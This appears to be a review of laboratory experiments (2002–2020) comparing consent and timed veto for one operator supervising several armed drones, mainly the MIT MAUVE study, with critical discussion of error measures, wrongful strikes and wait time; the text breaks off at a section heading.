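# Laboratory Experiments on Timed Veto and Consent in Supervising Several Armed Drones

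## How consent and timed veto work, and what counts as an error

Consent and timed veto are two ways of sharing the decision to attack between a computer and a person who supervises several armed drones. Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, or timed veto, the automation announces an action and carries it out unless the operator stops it in time. The veto window is the time between the announcement and the automatic execution. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested both arrangements in the laboratory by giving a person at a simulator a few aircraft and a list of targets, then recording the person's mistakes. Most of these experiments date from 2002 to 2020.

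Staffing is the main reason for the research. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, wrote that a Predator drone then needed a crew of three in direct control and many more people in support. The military hoped to reverse that ratio, so that one person would supervise several aircraft. Eight years later, *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (2013), the final report on a US Air Force project, still described one operator with several aircraft at a single workstation as a vision to work towards. An operator in that position has little time for any one aircraft. Consent requires the operator to act for every strike, while veto requires action only when something is wrong.

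### The operator's job

The general name for this kind of work is supervisory control. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes it as a cycle in which the person plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, steps in when necessary and learns from the result. How much the person has to monitor and step in depends on how good the planning and instructions were.

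In MAUVE, the simulator that Mitchell and colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the operator supervises four aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. A map on one screen shows each aircraft as an icon that is orange when the aircraft is circling, yellow when it is arming and red when it is firing. Diamonds mark the targets, red while they are open to attack and grey once they are destroyed or past their deadline. Striped yellow circles mark areas where the enemy can hit the aircraft, and these can grow, move, vanish or appear during the mission. The aircraft steer themselves along routes from an air tasking order, the schedule that matches aircraft with targets and times.

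Most of the operator's work comes from changes to that schedule. When a new target appears, the operator adds it to an aircraft's route. When a threat area appears across a route, the operator drags the route around it. When intelligence withdraws a target, the operator must make sure that nothing attacks it. Re-planning tempo is how often such events force the operator to change the mission plan.

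Messages arrive in a chat window throughout. Red ones come from intelligence commanders and require an immediate change of plan. Bold black ones are questions from a superior, such as how many targets are due in the next five minutes. Plain black ones only give information. Answering questions is the operator's lowest priority, so Mitchell and colleagues could use the delay before an answer to measure spare mental capacity.

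In MAUVE, the operator checks a target by comparing it with the latest orders. In other simulators, the operator also has to judge what is in images.

### Levels five and six

Researchers usually describe how much of a task the computer does with a ten-step scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Each step is called a level of automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which introduced the scale, is about remotely controlling undersea vehicles for jobs such as searching and recovering objects, which are quite different from releasing weapons. Levels 2 and 3, at which the computer offers a full set of options or a short list, matter little here, as do levels 8 and 9, which differ only in when the computer tells the person what it has done.

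| Level | What the computer does | What that means for a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator chooses the target and fires |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The operator sees a recommendation and fires, or does not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The aircraft fires after a yes (consent) |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The aircraft fires unless it receives a no (timed veto) |
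| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The operator hears about the strike afterwards |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The operator has no part in it |

Level 6 is the last level at which a person can prevent a particular strike. The scale does not specify how long the veto window lasts, so a system that allows five seconds and one that allows five minutes are both Level 6. Level 5 formally has no time limit, but in practice it has one whenever the target can be attacked only for a limited time.

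The number also covers only one part of the job. Chen and colleagues give a later version of the scale that applies to choosing a decision or action, alongside three other stages of information processing: gathering information, analysing it, and carrying out the action. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. The architecture in *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) has separate levels for allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. "Level 5" for the weapon therefore doesn't show whether a person or the computer found the target and interpreted the image. An operator with full power to refuse may still depend on the computer for all the information behind that decision.

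### One strike under each procedure

Suppose a new target appears on the MAUVE map and the operator assigns it to aircraft 4. The aircraft flies there, arrives early and circles. A ten-second arming window opens, followed immediately by a twenty-second firing window. Arming takes three to seven seconds, and firing takes about the same.

At level 6 the computer arms and fires the weapon by itself once the aircraft is over the target and within the time window. Up to 30 seconds before each step, a box appears beside the aircraft's timeline with the name of the target, the action and a countdown. The box is yellow for arming and red for firing. The operator can stop the action there, or can take the target off the aircraft's route, which needs more clicks. If the operator does neither, the computer fires the weapon. The aircraft then spends 45 seconds assessing the damage, if the plan calls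 for that, and flies on.

Now suppose that intelligence withdraws the target in a red message shortly before the countdown starts. The countdown starts anyway, because the computer's rules cover only position and timing, and the plan for aircraft 4 still includes the target. The operator is responsible for judging whether the attack is still appropriate, but is busy steering aircraft 2 out of a threat area. Thirty seconds pass without a veto, and aircraft 4 destroys a target it should have left alone.

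MAUVE has no level 5, so the consent version is hypothetical. Everything is the same until the box appears. The box now contains a request for approval, and the computer arms and fires only if the operator approves. The operator is just as busy with aircraft 2 and never looks. The firing window closes, aircraft 4 goes on circling with its weapon aboard, and the withdrawn target survives, as a valid target would have.

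A wrongful strike is an attack on a target that should not have been attacked, whoever or whatever fired. A missed target is a valid target that was not attacked within its permitted time. The possible outcomes under consent are as follows.

| Consent | Operator approves | Operator stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Valid target | Correct strike | Missed target |
| Invalid target | Wrongful strike | Target correctly spared |

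Under timed veto, the operator's one available act is to stop the strike.

| Timed veto | Operator vetoes | Operator stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Valid target | Missed target | Correct strike |
| Invalid target | Target correctly spared | Wrongful strike |

The right-hand columns show that the same lapse of attention leads to different errors under consent and veto. Under consent, silence always spares the target, so a lapse does harm only when it causes the operator to miss a valid target. Under veto, silence always lets the attack proceed, so a lapse does harm only when it allows a wrongful strike on an invalid target.

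Mitchell and colleagues left levels 3 and 5 out of their experiment because they considered them similar to levels 4 and 6. That is probably fair for the screen layout, but levels 5 and 6 have opposite results when a distracted operator doesn't respond, because the system does not act without consent at level 5 and acts once the time for a veto runs out at level 6.

How often each kind of harm occurs depends on automation reliability, the share of the automation's recommendations that are correct. Call it *r*, and let *q* be the chance that the operator overlooks any given proposal. If the operator judges perfectly whenever he or she does look, and if lapses fall on valid and invalid targets alike, then:

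- consent produces *r* × *q* missed targets per proposal and no wrongful strikes;
- veto produces (1 − *r*) × *q* wrongful strikes per proposal and no missed targets.

If the automation makes 100 proposals with a reliability of 90 percent and the operator overlooks one in five, consent yields 18 missed targets and veto yields 2 wrongful strikes. At a reliability of 60 percent, the figures are 12 and 8. These numbers are invented, but they show why counts of total errors tend to make the veto look better when the automation is good. Whether 2 wrongful strikes are better or worse than 18 missed targets depends on how much harm each error does, which these counts don't measure.

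Real operators sometimes misjudge. Under consent, they can mistakenly approve a wrongful strike, and automation bias (accepting the computer's answer without looking for evidence against it) makes this more likely. They can also still miss targets under veto, because in MAUVE the computer fires only if the aircraft is at the right target at the right time, and the operator is responsible for getting it there.

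The lack of a veto is also hard to interpret afterwards, because an operator who checks a valid target and lets the countdown run leaves the same record as one who never saw the box.

### Omission or commission

Besides outcomes such as wrongful strikes and missed targets, psychologists classify what the operator did. The operator makes an error of omission by failing to do something the situation required, and an error of commission by doing something it did not warrant.

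Under consent, wrongful strikes and missed targets correspond fairly well to errors of commission and omission. A wrongful strike requires a mistaken approval, while a target can be missed through a lapse. Under veto, the correspondence is reversed. The operator causes a wrongful strike by failing to veto it, and a missed target by vetoing a correct strike.

The literature does not classify these errors consistently. Mitchell and colleagues define the two errors in much the same way as above, then count attacks on withdrawn targets as errors of commission, including those that the computer carried out at level 6. In their conclusions, however, they describe the level 6 cases as failures to veto, which makes them omissions. They are also inconsistent about the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the war in Iraq, killing three people. They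 say in one chapter that the operators failed to recognise that the system had locked onto the wrong target, but in another they use the accident to illustrate errors of commission.

When an operator lets the countdown run out and the system wrongly fires, the error can reasonably be called either commission or omission. It is a commission if the person and the computer are treated as one unit, because that unit fired when it should have held fire. One can also argue that an operator who watches the countdown and lets it run has accepted the recommendation, and that accepting is an action. But if only the operator's use of the controls counts, the error is an omission, because the operator did nothing with them.

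It is clearest to use "wrongful strike" for the outcome, and "omission" and "commission" only for the operator's own conduct. Failing to veto a wrongful strike is an omission, whether the operator overlooked the box or saw it and misjudged the target. Mistakenly approving one is a commission. By these definitions, what Mitchell and colleagues call errors of commission at level 6 are wrongful strikes caused by omission.

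### What the percentages are percentages of

Four rates recur in the experiments, and each has its own denominator.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | Missed targets | All valid targets that came due for attack |
| Neglect rate | Requests that expire before the operator opens them | All requests sent to the operator |
| Accuracy | Correct decisions by the operator | Requests that the operator answered |
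| Agreement with the automation | Decisions that match the automation's recommendation | Answered requests that came with a recommendation |

These measures can differ widely for the same operator. For example, an operator receives 100 yes-or-no requests, lets 20 expire unopened and answers 80, so the neglect rate is 20 percent. Among the 80, the automation's recommendation is right 64 times and wrong 16 times. The operator accepts 62 of the right recommendations and overrules 10 of the wrong ones, which makes 72 correct decisions. Accuracy is 90 percent of the answered requests, although only 72 of all 100 requests ended in a correct decision. Agreement is 85 percent, because the operator also accepted 6 wrong recommendations. An operator who made no mistakes would have agreed only 80 percent of the time, so high agreement does not indicate good judgment unless the automation is nearly always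 right.

Agreement is especially hard to measure under veto because the automation carries out its recommendation even if the operator never opens the veto box. Anyone who counts only outcomes will record that as agreement, whereas an unopened request under consent is plainly neglect.

Wrongful strikes also need to be measured against the number of invalid targets that an aircraft was in a position to attack. In MAUVE, that number varied between operators because their earlier handling of the mission affected how many chances for a wrongful strike arose.

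"Neglect time", a term Mitchell and colleagues take from research on ground robots, is how long an operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance drops too far. It measures the vehicle's independence and, despite its name, is unrelated to expired requests.

### The main simulators

MAUVE (Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment) is the MIT simulator with four aircraft, and it offers decision support at levels 1, 2, 4 and 6. The US Air Force Research Laboratory used MIIIRO and ALOA. MIIIRO is a testbed for studying how well one operator manages a mission with several aircraft. ALOA began as an architecture for testing adaptive autonomy, in which the level of automation can change during the mission.

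## The MIT experiment with a 30-second veto over four armed aircraft

Mitchell and colleagues built MAUVE to find out how much help a computer should give one person supervising four armed aircraft. Twelve people took part in their experiment, described in a 2005 report for Boeing. Nine were Air Force officers or officer trainees, and nine had piloting experience, with an average of about 120 flight hours. None had operated drones, apart from a little practice with store-bought remote-controlled planes.

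Each participant worked at only one level of automation, with three people at each level, and did two 30-minute sessions after 90 to 120 minutes of training. Both sessions had 19 targets and began with a plan that would have met every deadline if nothing had changed. The low-tempo session had 7 changes of plan, which came one at a time about three minutes apart, while the high-tempo session had 13, and two or three could arrive within a minute. The aircraft flew about four times faster than real ones, to fit a strike of several hours into half an hour, but the countdowns ran in real time.

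| Name in the experiment | Level | What the computer did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed the schedule as a table of times | The operator |
| Passive | 2 | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | The operator |
| Active | 4 | Added warnings of busy periods and recommended delays | The operator |
| Super active | 6 | Drew the timeline, then armed and fired unless vetoed | The computer |

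Only the last group, super active, had a veto. Operators in the other three groups fired every weapon by hand, using schedule displays of varying quality, and no group worked by consent. Comparing the passive and super active groups comes closest to isolating the effect of the veto, because both saw the same timeline and differed in whether the operator or the computer armed and fired the weapons.

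### From countdown to cancellation

The two 30-second countdowns overlap, so the operator has at most 40 seconds between the first warning and the start of firing. If a target's firing window opens at 12:10:00, the arming box can appear at 12:09:20 and the firing box at 12:09:30. The computer arms the weapon at 12:09:50 and fires at 12:10:00. The original plan allows 30 seconds of slack, so an aircraft that has kept to it arrives over the target just as the first box appears. If the aircraft is late, the computer can still arm its weapon inside the firing window, but it won't begin an action that it can't finish before the window closes.

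If intelligence withdraws the target at 12:09:00, the operator gets a message with a sound alert. The operator can then take the target off the route immediately, or wait 20 seconds for the arming box and veto the attack there. After a veto, the aircraft circles over the target until the operator sends it somewhere else.

At the other three levels, the aircraft circles without firing until the operator clicks an arming button and then a firing button. A wrongful strike at those levels requires the operator to click "fire" after the cancellation, whereas under the veto it happens if the operator fails to stop the strike in time. On that basis alone, one would expect far more wrongful strikes in the veto group.

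### Eight wrongful strikes

Over all 24 sessions there were eight wrongful strikes, one at low tempo and seven at high tempo. The p-value for that difference, which is the chance of seeing one at least as large if tempo had no effect, is 0.034. Part of the rise occurred because each person had more chances to make the error, with nominally two withdrawn targets at low tempo and three at high tempo. But the error rate also rose, from 1 in 24 (4 percent) to 7 in 36 (19 percent), so the extra target does not account for the whole increase.

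The level of automation made no detectable difference to the number of wrongful strikes (p = 0.878). The manual group had the most, the veto group came second, and the passive and active groups tied for the fewest. Yet Mitchell and colleagues write in their executive summary that management by exception, the veto condition, had "a greater number of catastrophic events", in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target. The raw counts support this only in comparison with the passive and active groups. The claim omits the manual group, which did worse, and the lack of a statistically detectable difference. "Friendly" is also a stretch, since the body of the report describes these only as targets that the tasking order had removed.

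By a rough count, the veto group's rate of wrongful strikes was about average. Its three operators had a nominal five chances each to correctly cancel an attack, or 15 in all, and did so 13 times. That would leave two wrongful strikes, or 13 percent, the same rate as for all 12 participants together (8 of a nominal 60).

These results do not show that the veto is as safe as firing by hand. With three people per group, the experiment could easily have missed even a large difference, and the confidence intervals for these eight errors, given later, are wide. The number of real chances to make an error also varied, and an operator who ran the mission badly may have had fewer than one who kept every aircraft on time.

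The manual group's result is odd because those operators had to press the buttons themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest two reasons. These operators had developed a habit of scanning back and forth between the screens, which kept them informed but became so automatic that they fired as part of the routine. They were also very busy and usually received the order to cancel only shortly before the attack was due. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

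### Did the veto group trust the computer too much?

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a 2006 analysis of the same experiment, argued that the veto group showed signs of automation bias. The group scored highest for awareness of the current situation, yet had more wrongful strikes than the passive and active groups. If these operators knew what was going on, their failure to stop the computer looks like complacency, in that they left arming and firing to the machine and did not check each release against the latest orders.

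Cummings and Mitchell write in their discussion that this "may be" a case of automation bias, but in their conclusions they write that the operators "exhibited evidence" of it. The cautious wording is better, because the manual group had no automated firing to defer to and still had more wrongful strikes. A count of wrongful strikes is therefore not enough to show bias. That would require knowing whether the veto operators had read the cancellation and looked at the box, and what they believed when they did not veto the strike.

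The awareness score is also questionable. Mitchell and colleagues originally measured awareness by how accurately people answered questions in the chat window and by a rating the experimenters derived from four features of the session. These features were damaging entries into threat areas, time spent circling at missed or withdrawn targets, targets missed through inattention, and the share of plan changes handled correctly. The two measures disagreed, so the team kept only the rating. Cummings and Mitchell give the same p-values for awareness but attribute them to the chat questions. If the original account is right, the paradox mostly disappears. The score for current awareness came from the first two features, and an aircraft that fires by itself seldom stays too long at a valid target, so the veto group would have done well on the second feature whatever its operators had noticed.

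Operators made only five of the 13 correct cancellations with the veto box. In the other eight, they removed the target from the route, though this took more clicks. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a sign that operators understood the problem and weren't just clicking on boxes. They also suggested that operators saw routes as their own job and firing as the computer's, and so were reluctant to interfere with firing. Timing may also explain the pattern, because operators could remove a target as soon as the message arrived, while the veto box appeared only for the last 30 seconds. If so, they were using the veto sensibly, as a last resort for targets they hadn't already dealt with.

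Cummings and Mitchell concluded that management by exception may not be acceptable for releasing weapons, where a mistaken automatic action has such serious consequences, but may suit reconnaissance. That conclusion does not depend on the experiment having demonstrated bias, because it follows from the fact that the system acts when an operator fails to respond.

### Performance and workload

Mitchell and colleagues also scored each session out of 1,000, based on targets correctly destroyed and damage assessments completed, with deductions for wrongful strikes, hits from enemy defences and late returns to base. The p-values for the main measures are below. Researchers usually count a result as significant if its p-value is under 0.05.

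| Measure | Effect of tempo | Effect of automation level |
|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 0.001 | 0.076 |
| Wrongful strikes | 0.034 | 0.878 |
| Delay in answering chat questions | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Workload as rated by the operator | under 0.001 | 0.779 |
| Total wait time | under 0.001 | 0.018 |

Tempo affected every measure in the table, while automation had a weaker and less consistent effect. At low tempo the four groups' performance scores were statistically indistinguishable. At high tempo the veto group scored higher than the active group (p = 0.032), but not significantly higher than the manual or passive groups. The comparison with the passive group is the one that isolates the effect of automatic firing. The "best performance" that the executive summary attributes to the veto is therefore a clear advantage over only one group, which had a poor display.

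The scoring also favours a system that fires readily. A wrongful strike lost an operator 45 points, the same number earned by destroying a medium-priority target of average difficulty, so one more correct strike could make up for it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their suggestions for future work, saying that bombing a wrong target is probably much worse than missing a valid one. A heavier penalty might have changed the ranking of the groups.

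The experiment used response times to chat questions to gauge spare mental capacity. As expected, the manual group, which had the most to do, answered more slowly than the passive group (p = 0.001) and the active group (p = 0.017). The veto group had the least to do but was not reliably faster than the manual group, a result Mitchell and colleagues had not expected. They think operators who no longer fired the weapons had to work harder mentally to keep track of events. That is a reasonable guess, though at low tempo the veto group did answer somewhat faster than the manual group (p = 0.061).

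Overall, they preferred the passive level, even though it never performed best. It kept workload low, tied for the fewest wrongful strikes and had no serious weakness.

### Where the waiting came from

Wait time is time during which a vehicle needs the operator's attention and its task suffers for lack of it. Mitchell and colleagues divided it into three kinds:

- Interaction wait time builds up while the operator is already working on the aircraft, for example planning its way out of a threat area.
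- Queue wait time builds up while the operator finishes with another aircraft and then turns directly to this one.
- Situation awareness wait time builds up while the aircraft needs help and the operator hasn't realised it.

The total waiting time is the sum of the three kinds, with overlapping periods counted only once. For example, if aircraft 1 and aircraft 3 need new routes at the same moment, the operator might spend 20 seconds on aircraft 1 and then 15 on aircraft 3. That makes 35 seconds of interaction waiting and 20 seconds of queueing. Meanwhile, aircraft 4 circles over an expired target for two minutes before the operator notices, which adds 120 seconds of the third kind. The three kinds sum to 175 seconds, but if everything began together, the total is only 120.

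At least one aircraft was waiting for an average of 346 seconds per session, or nearly a fifth of the time. Waiting that the operator hadn't noticed made up 63 percent of wait time at low tempo and 72 percent at high tempo. Queueing rose from 5 to 11 percent, and interaction made up the rest. Unnoticed needs didn't arise especially often, but each lasted much longer than an ordinary interaction because it continued until the operator happened to look.

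Mitchell and colleagues had predicted that more automation would steadily reduce interaction and queue waiting. Interaction waiting did fall and was lower in the active and veto groups than in the other two. Queue waiting also followed the prediction, except that it was unexpectedly high in the active group. They had also expected unnoticed waiting to be lowest at the middle levels of automation, because they thought people lose track when they are either overloaded or bored. Instead it was lowest in the veto group and highest in the active group, although the overall effect of automation was not significant (p = 0.144). Their explanation is that participants had no time to be bored, so any reduction in workload helped.

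The 63 and 72 percent probably overstate how much the operators failed to notice. The experimenters inferred attention afterwards, assuming that operators always attended to the aircraft they had selected. They then put whatever did not fit the first two categories into the third, so an operator who saw that an aircraft was in trouble and decided to leave it would count as unaware.

Some overloaded operators did something close to that at high tempo. Cummings and Mitchell compare two of them. One concentrated on a couple of aircraft at a time, missed three targets and briefly let an aircraft stray into a danger area. The other tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, missed six targets and sent another through a threat area. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that it is better to neglect some aircraft deliberately than to manage all of them badly. That may well be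 right, but they describe only two flights to support it.

The strong link between unnoticed waiting and poor scores (a correlation of −0.894) also needs some discounting, because the two measures would move together even if awareness had no effect. A missed target automatically added 30 seconds of waiting and lost the operator that target's points. Time in a threat area counted as waiting too, and brought penalties for hits.

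Still, nobody disputes that operators overlooked things, and a faster interface can't shorten a delay that starts because the operator isn't looking. From this, Mitchell and colleagues inferred that one person can supervise only a limited number of vehicles, however autonomous they become. Wait time later became a term in formulas for that number, called fan-out.

### Why the "active" level did worst

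The active level was expected to work best. Other researchers had found that people do well when a computer makes suggestions and leaves the decision to them, and Ruff and colleagues had reported that consent worked better than both manual control and veto for supervising several aircraft. Mitchell and colleagues considered their active level the closest equivalent to consent, so its failure surprised them. Cummings and Mitchell wrote that consent, in the form of this display, had produced the worst performance. Brzezinski and Cummings (2006), in *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*, simply called the active level management by consent.

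The comparison doesn't hold up because the computer at the active level proposed only changes to the timetable and carried out none of them. An operator who liked a suggestion had to send a request to an outside authority, which could refuse it. The computer never proposed a strike, and operators armed and fired by hand, as they did at the passive level. The poor result is therefore evidence about a scheduling aid and doesn't show how people would perform if they had to approve each attack.

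The display was meant to prevent overload. The computer searched up to 15 minutes ahead for periods when two or more aircraft would be arming, firing or assessing damage at once. It dimmed the rest of the timeline to highlight these overlaps and recommended delaying one of the targets. Each recommendation addressed only one overlap, and following it sometimes created another later.

To move a deadline the operator pressed a button and waited five seconds for an answer, during which no other request was possible. The probability of approval depended on how early the request came:

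P(approval) = 1 − e^(−t/450)

where *t* is the number of seconds left before the deadline. This gives about 86 percent at fifteen minutes, 49 percent at five minutes, 12 percent at one minute and 6 percent at 30 seconds. Participants did not know the formula, but they did know that early requests had a better chance.

At high tempo, operators at the active level made an average of 27 requests per session, compared with 5 in the manual group and between 12 and 16 in the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues observed people asking for the same delay repeatedly until the last instant, and attributed this to the human tendency to overestimate small probabilities. By the formula, however, someone who starts a minute before the deadline and asks every five seconds has a 58 percent chance of eventually getting the delay, if each answer is an independent draw. So persistence may often have worked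 for that one target. But it took up a minute in which the other three aircraft went unsupervised, and the new deadline often made the same aircraft late for its next targets.

The warnings also drew operators' attention to overlaps rather than to late arrivals, which were more serious. A late arrival means that the aircraft will miss its target unless someone intervenes, whereas an overlap means only that the operator may be busy later. Yet the active display lit overlaps brightly and showed a late arrival only as a small marker out of line with its window. In *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*, Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee describe a vicious circle in which bright overlaps prompted delay requests, the requests added to the workload, and busier operators relied even more on whatever was brightest. They add that operators pursued unlikely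 overlaps 15 minutes away as eagerly as likely ones in the next five minutes.

Operators in the active and passive groups stopped looking at the map and flew aircraft straight through plainly marked threat areas. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed an open window, even though the aircraft was circling over a different target. The manual group had no timeline and had to keep looking back at the map screen to check the clock, so its operators largely avoided these errors.

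At low tempo, the active group had enough spare time to make up for the wasted effort and did as well as the others. At high tempo, Cummings and colleagues found that it did significantly worse than the passive group (p = 0.027). That comparison is informative because the two displays shared the same timeline, but it involves only six people. Because the dimming and the recommendations always appeared together, we also can't tell which of them caused the worse performance.

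### The redesigned schedule displays

Brzezinski and Cummings tried to fix the display for a second experiment. They replaced the dimming with dashed outlines around overlapping targets and added a bar that showed whether a delay request had a low, medium or high chance of approval. The 15 participants were new and had no military experience. Operators again fired by hand at every level, so this experiment provides no evidence about the veto.

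The main addition was a small figure called StarVis beside each aircraft's timeline. It was a plain grey rectangle when the schedule had no problems. Triangles grew from the left side for late arrivals and from the right side for overlaps. They appeared at the top, middle or bottom according to the target's priority, and were taller when more targets were involved. The operator could tick a box next to a target to see the problems predicted if a delay for it went through, shown as yellow triangles.

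One group had a local version, in which ticking a box showed the effects on that target's own aircraft. Another had a "quasi-global" version, which showed the effects on all four aircraft, and a third had only the timeline. The local group scored higher than both the timeline group (p = 0.028) and the quasi-global group (p = 0.003), even though its display left out the overlaps that a delay to one aircraft can create with the others. The timeline and quasi-global groups did not differ significantly. Operators with the quasi-global version had to study four figures to judge one decision. They ticked and unticked boxes about 18 times on average, against 9 in the local group, apparently to work out what had changed.

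The local group had no wrongful strikes, and the quasi-global group had more than the group without StarVis. As in the first experiment, the numbers were too small for the difference to be significant.

The correlations fit the explanation for the active level's failure. Across all three displays, people who made more delay requests scored lower (r = −0.550), people who fixed more late arrivals scored higher (r = 0.553), and people who removed more overlaps scored slightly lower (r = −0.366). Cummings and colleagues concluded that it might be best to take overlaps off the StarVis figure or leave them to the computer. None of the three groups used the original dimmed display, so the second experiment didn't directly test whether the dimming caused the first result.

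## Experiments comparing consent with veto

The MIT experiment had no consent group, so it can't show whether operators do better when they must approve every action or when they need only stop the wrong ones. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had already compared the two in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002) and found that consent worked better. Two years later, Ruff and other colleagues compared them again and found no difference.

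### Consent ahead in 2002

Operators in the 2002 experiment supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft in a target acquisition task (detecting, locating and identifying targets). They used manual control, consent or veto, with a decision aid that was right either 95 or 100 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell class consent as level 5 and veto as level 6, so an unanswered proposal lapses under consent but goes ahead under veto.

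Coovert, Prewett and colleagues (2010), in *Development of Principles for Multimodal Displays in Army Human-Robot Operations*, reviewed this experiment along with many others on controlling robots. They report that consent gave the best performance, and explain that it kept operators "in the loop" while still letting them cope with more aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell add that operators were most aware of the situation under consent. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, say consent had clear advantages over both alternatives. None of these reviewers quantifies the advantage, so designers can't learn from them how many mistakes consent would prevent.

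The number of aircraft affected each measure differently. Operators with one aircraft were best at rejecting the aid's mistakes, operators with two had the best targeting accuracy, and operators with four reported the most workload. Coovert and colleagues do not list wrongful strikes among their measures, so the experiment shows an advantage for consent only in handling targets and bad advice.

It is also hard to measure how well operators catch mistakes when the aid is this reliable. At 95 percent reliability, the aid errs about once in 20 proposals, so an operator has to review about 200 proposals to see ten mistakes. If the operator catches five of them, the 50 percent catch rate has a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points either way. The perfect aid made no mistakes, so any advantage consent had with it must have come from something other than stopping bad proposals, such as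 a better grasp of what the aircraft were doing.

Cummings and Mitchell raise a different objection, which also applies to the 2004 experiment. They divide the control of a drone into three nested loops. The innermost is flying the aircraft, the next is navigation, and the outermost is managing the mission and the payload, including any weapons. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. Ruff and colleagues applied one level of automation across all three, so their results don't show which loop benefited. Automatic flying might free an operator's attention while automatic targeting makes the operator less attentive, and the experiment would measure only the net effect. The MIT team avoided this problem by holding the two inner loops constant and varying only the outermost.

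### No difference in 2004

In *Exploring Automation Issues in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2004), Ruff and colleagues used the MIIIRO simulator and gave each operator two or four aircraft. They measured performance on targeting and navigation tasks, response time to system alerts, and perceived workload. According to Coovert and colleagues, operators did better on every performance measure with two aircraft than with four, and the automation's reliability mattered more than its level. Cummings and Mitchell report that the advantage consent had shown in 2002 did not reappear.

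This suggests that the 2002 ranking depends on conditions. It doesn't establish that consent and veto are equally good, because an experiment can miss a real difference.

One of those conditions is what the operator is vetoing. Part of the work in 2004 was navigation, and a veto over a route carries less risk than a veto over a weapon. An operator who overlooks a bad route can usually redraw it after the aircraft has set off, with some delay or exposure to enemy defences, but cannot undo a strike. An experiment that mixes the two kinds of task may therefore make the veto look safer than it would be for weapons alone.

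### Who selects the task

Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009), in *Effects of System Automation Management Strategies and Multi-mission Operator-to-vehicle Ratio*, varied both the automation management strategy and the number of aircraft per operator. They expected the best ratio of operators to aircraft to depend on the level of automation, and suggested that future systems may need to change that level during a mission.

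They define consent as the operator selecting the task to be executed, and exception as the computer selecting it. These definitions differ from the ones that matter for a strike, because a computer can select a target and still wait for approval, as at level 5, and an operator can select the target and leave the computer to fire unless vetoed, as in MAUVE. Differences between their two strategies are relevant to the timed veto only to the extent that a selection was carried out when the operator did not respond.

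The choice of words matters beyond this experiment. The MIT team's "active" display, which left both the timetable and the firing to people, was also called consent. Pooling all results labelled "consent" would therefore average three different jobs: approving an action, selecting a task and considering advice about a schedule. Coovert and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale. They decided against a meta-analysis, which would have combined the results statistically, because the studies were few and defined their variables inconsistently. Researchers had measured errors by points scored, targets identified or collisions avoided, which can't sensibly be added together.

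### When one task is automated and the next is not

If a designer sets a different level for each task, as Cummings and Mitchell's criticism might suggest, the level on one task may affect how people perform another. Calhoun and colleagues examined this in a 2011 paper. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, by Ruff and Calhoun for the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises several experiments on this effect with the ALOA simulator.

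Ruff and Calhoun describe a trial run in which operators rerouted one or three aircraft at three levels of automation. Operators took longer when automation was high because they spent time checking an imperfect aid.

In the main experiment, new imaging tasks arrived several times per mission. Each time, the operator first divided the tasks among the aircraft and then adjusted their routes to match. The researchers set each job to either low automation, where the operator made more selections by hand, or high automation, where the computer did many steps. They also varied how reliable the routing aid was.

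Operators finished both jobs faster, on average, when the two had the same level of automation than when one was high and the other low. High automation also seemed to leave them more time for analysing images, the mission's most frequent task. Because the operators reported fairly low workload, the researchers ran a follow-on experiment with harder and more frequent tasks. Operators again did better on several measures when the levels matched. Porat and colleagues, summarising Calhoun's work, likewise report that matching helped on both main jobs and many secondary ones.

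Ruff and Calhoun attribute the result to mode errors, which occur when someone acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. That is plausible, but the effort of switching between two ways of working could also have slowed operators when levels were mixed. Clearer evidence of mode errors would be, for instance, operators waiting for the computer to do something it had left to them.

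These experiments compared low with high automation of allocation and routing. They did not compare consent with veto or vary the automation of weapon release. Even so, mode errors would be especially dangerous in a system that uses both consent and veto. For example, the computer might change routes unless the operator objects, but fire only with approval. An operator who has spent ten minutes letting good routes through has been practising approval by silence. If a mode change then puts weapons under veto too, an operator who missed it may believe that a strike is waiting for approval while its countdown runs.

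The finding also makes the MIT result harder to interpret. Operators in MAUVE's veto group changed routes by hand while the computer fired, whereas the other groups did both by hand. If mixing levels of automation impairs performance, some of the veto group's difficulties may have come from the mixture and would have been smaller with automatic routing. The MIT design can't separate the effect of the veto from the effect of mixing levels.

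Little of this evidence is recent. In 2016, Porat and colleagues were still citing the 2002 experiment for the comparison of consent with veto. By then, their own research had moved from how many aircraft one person can control to how best to distribute missions among operators and aircraft.

### How often the automation errs

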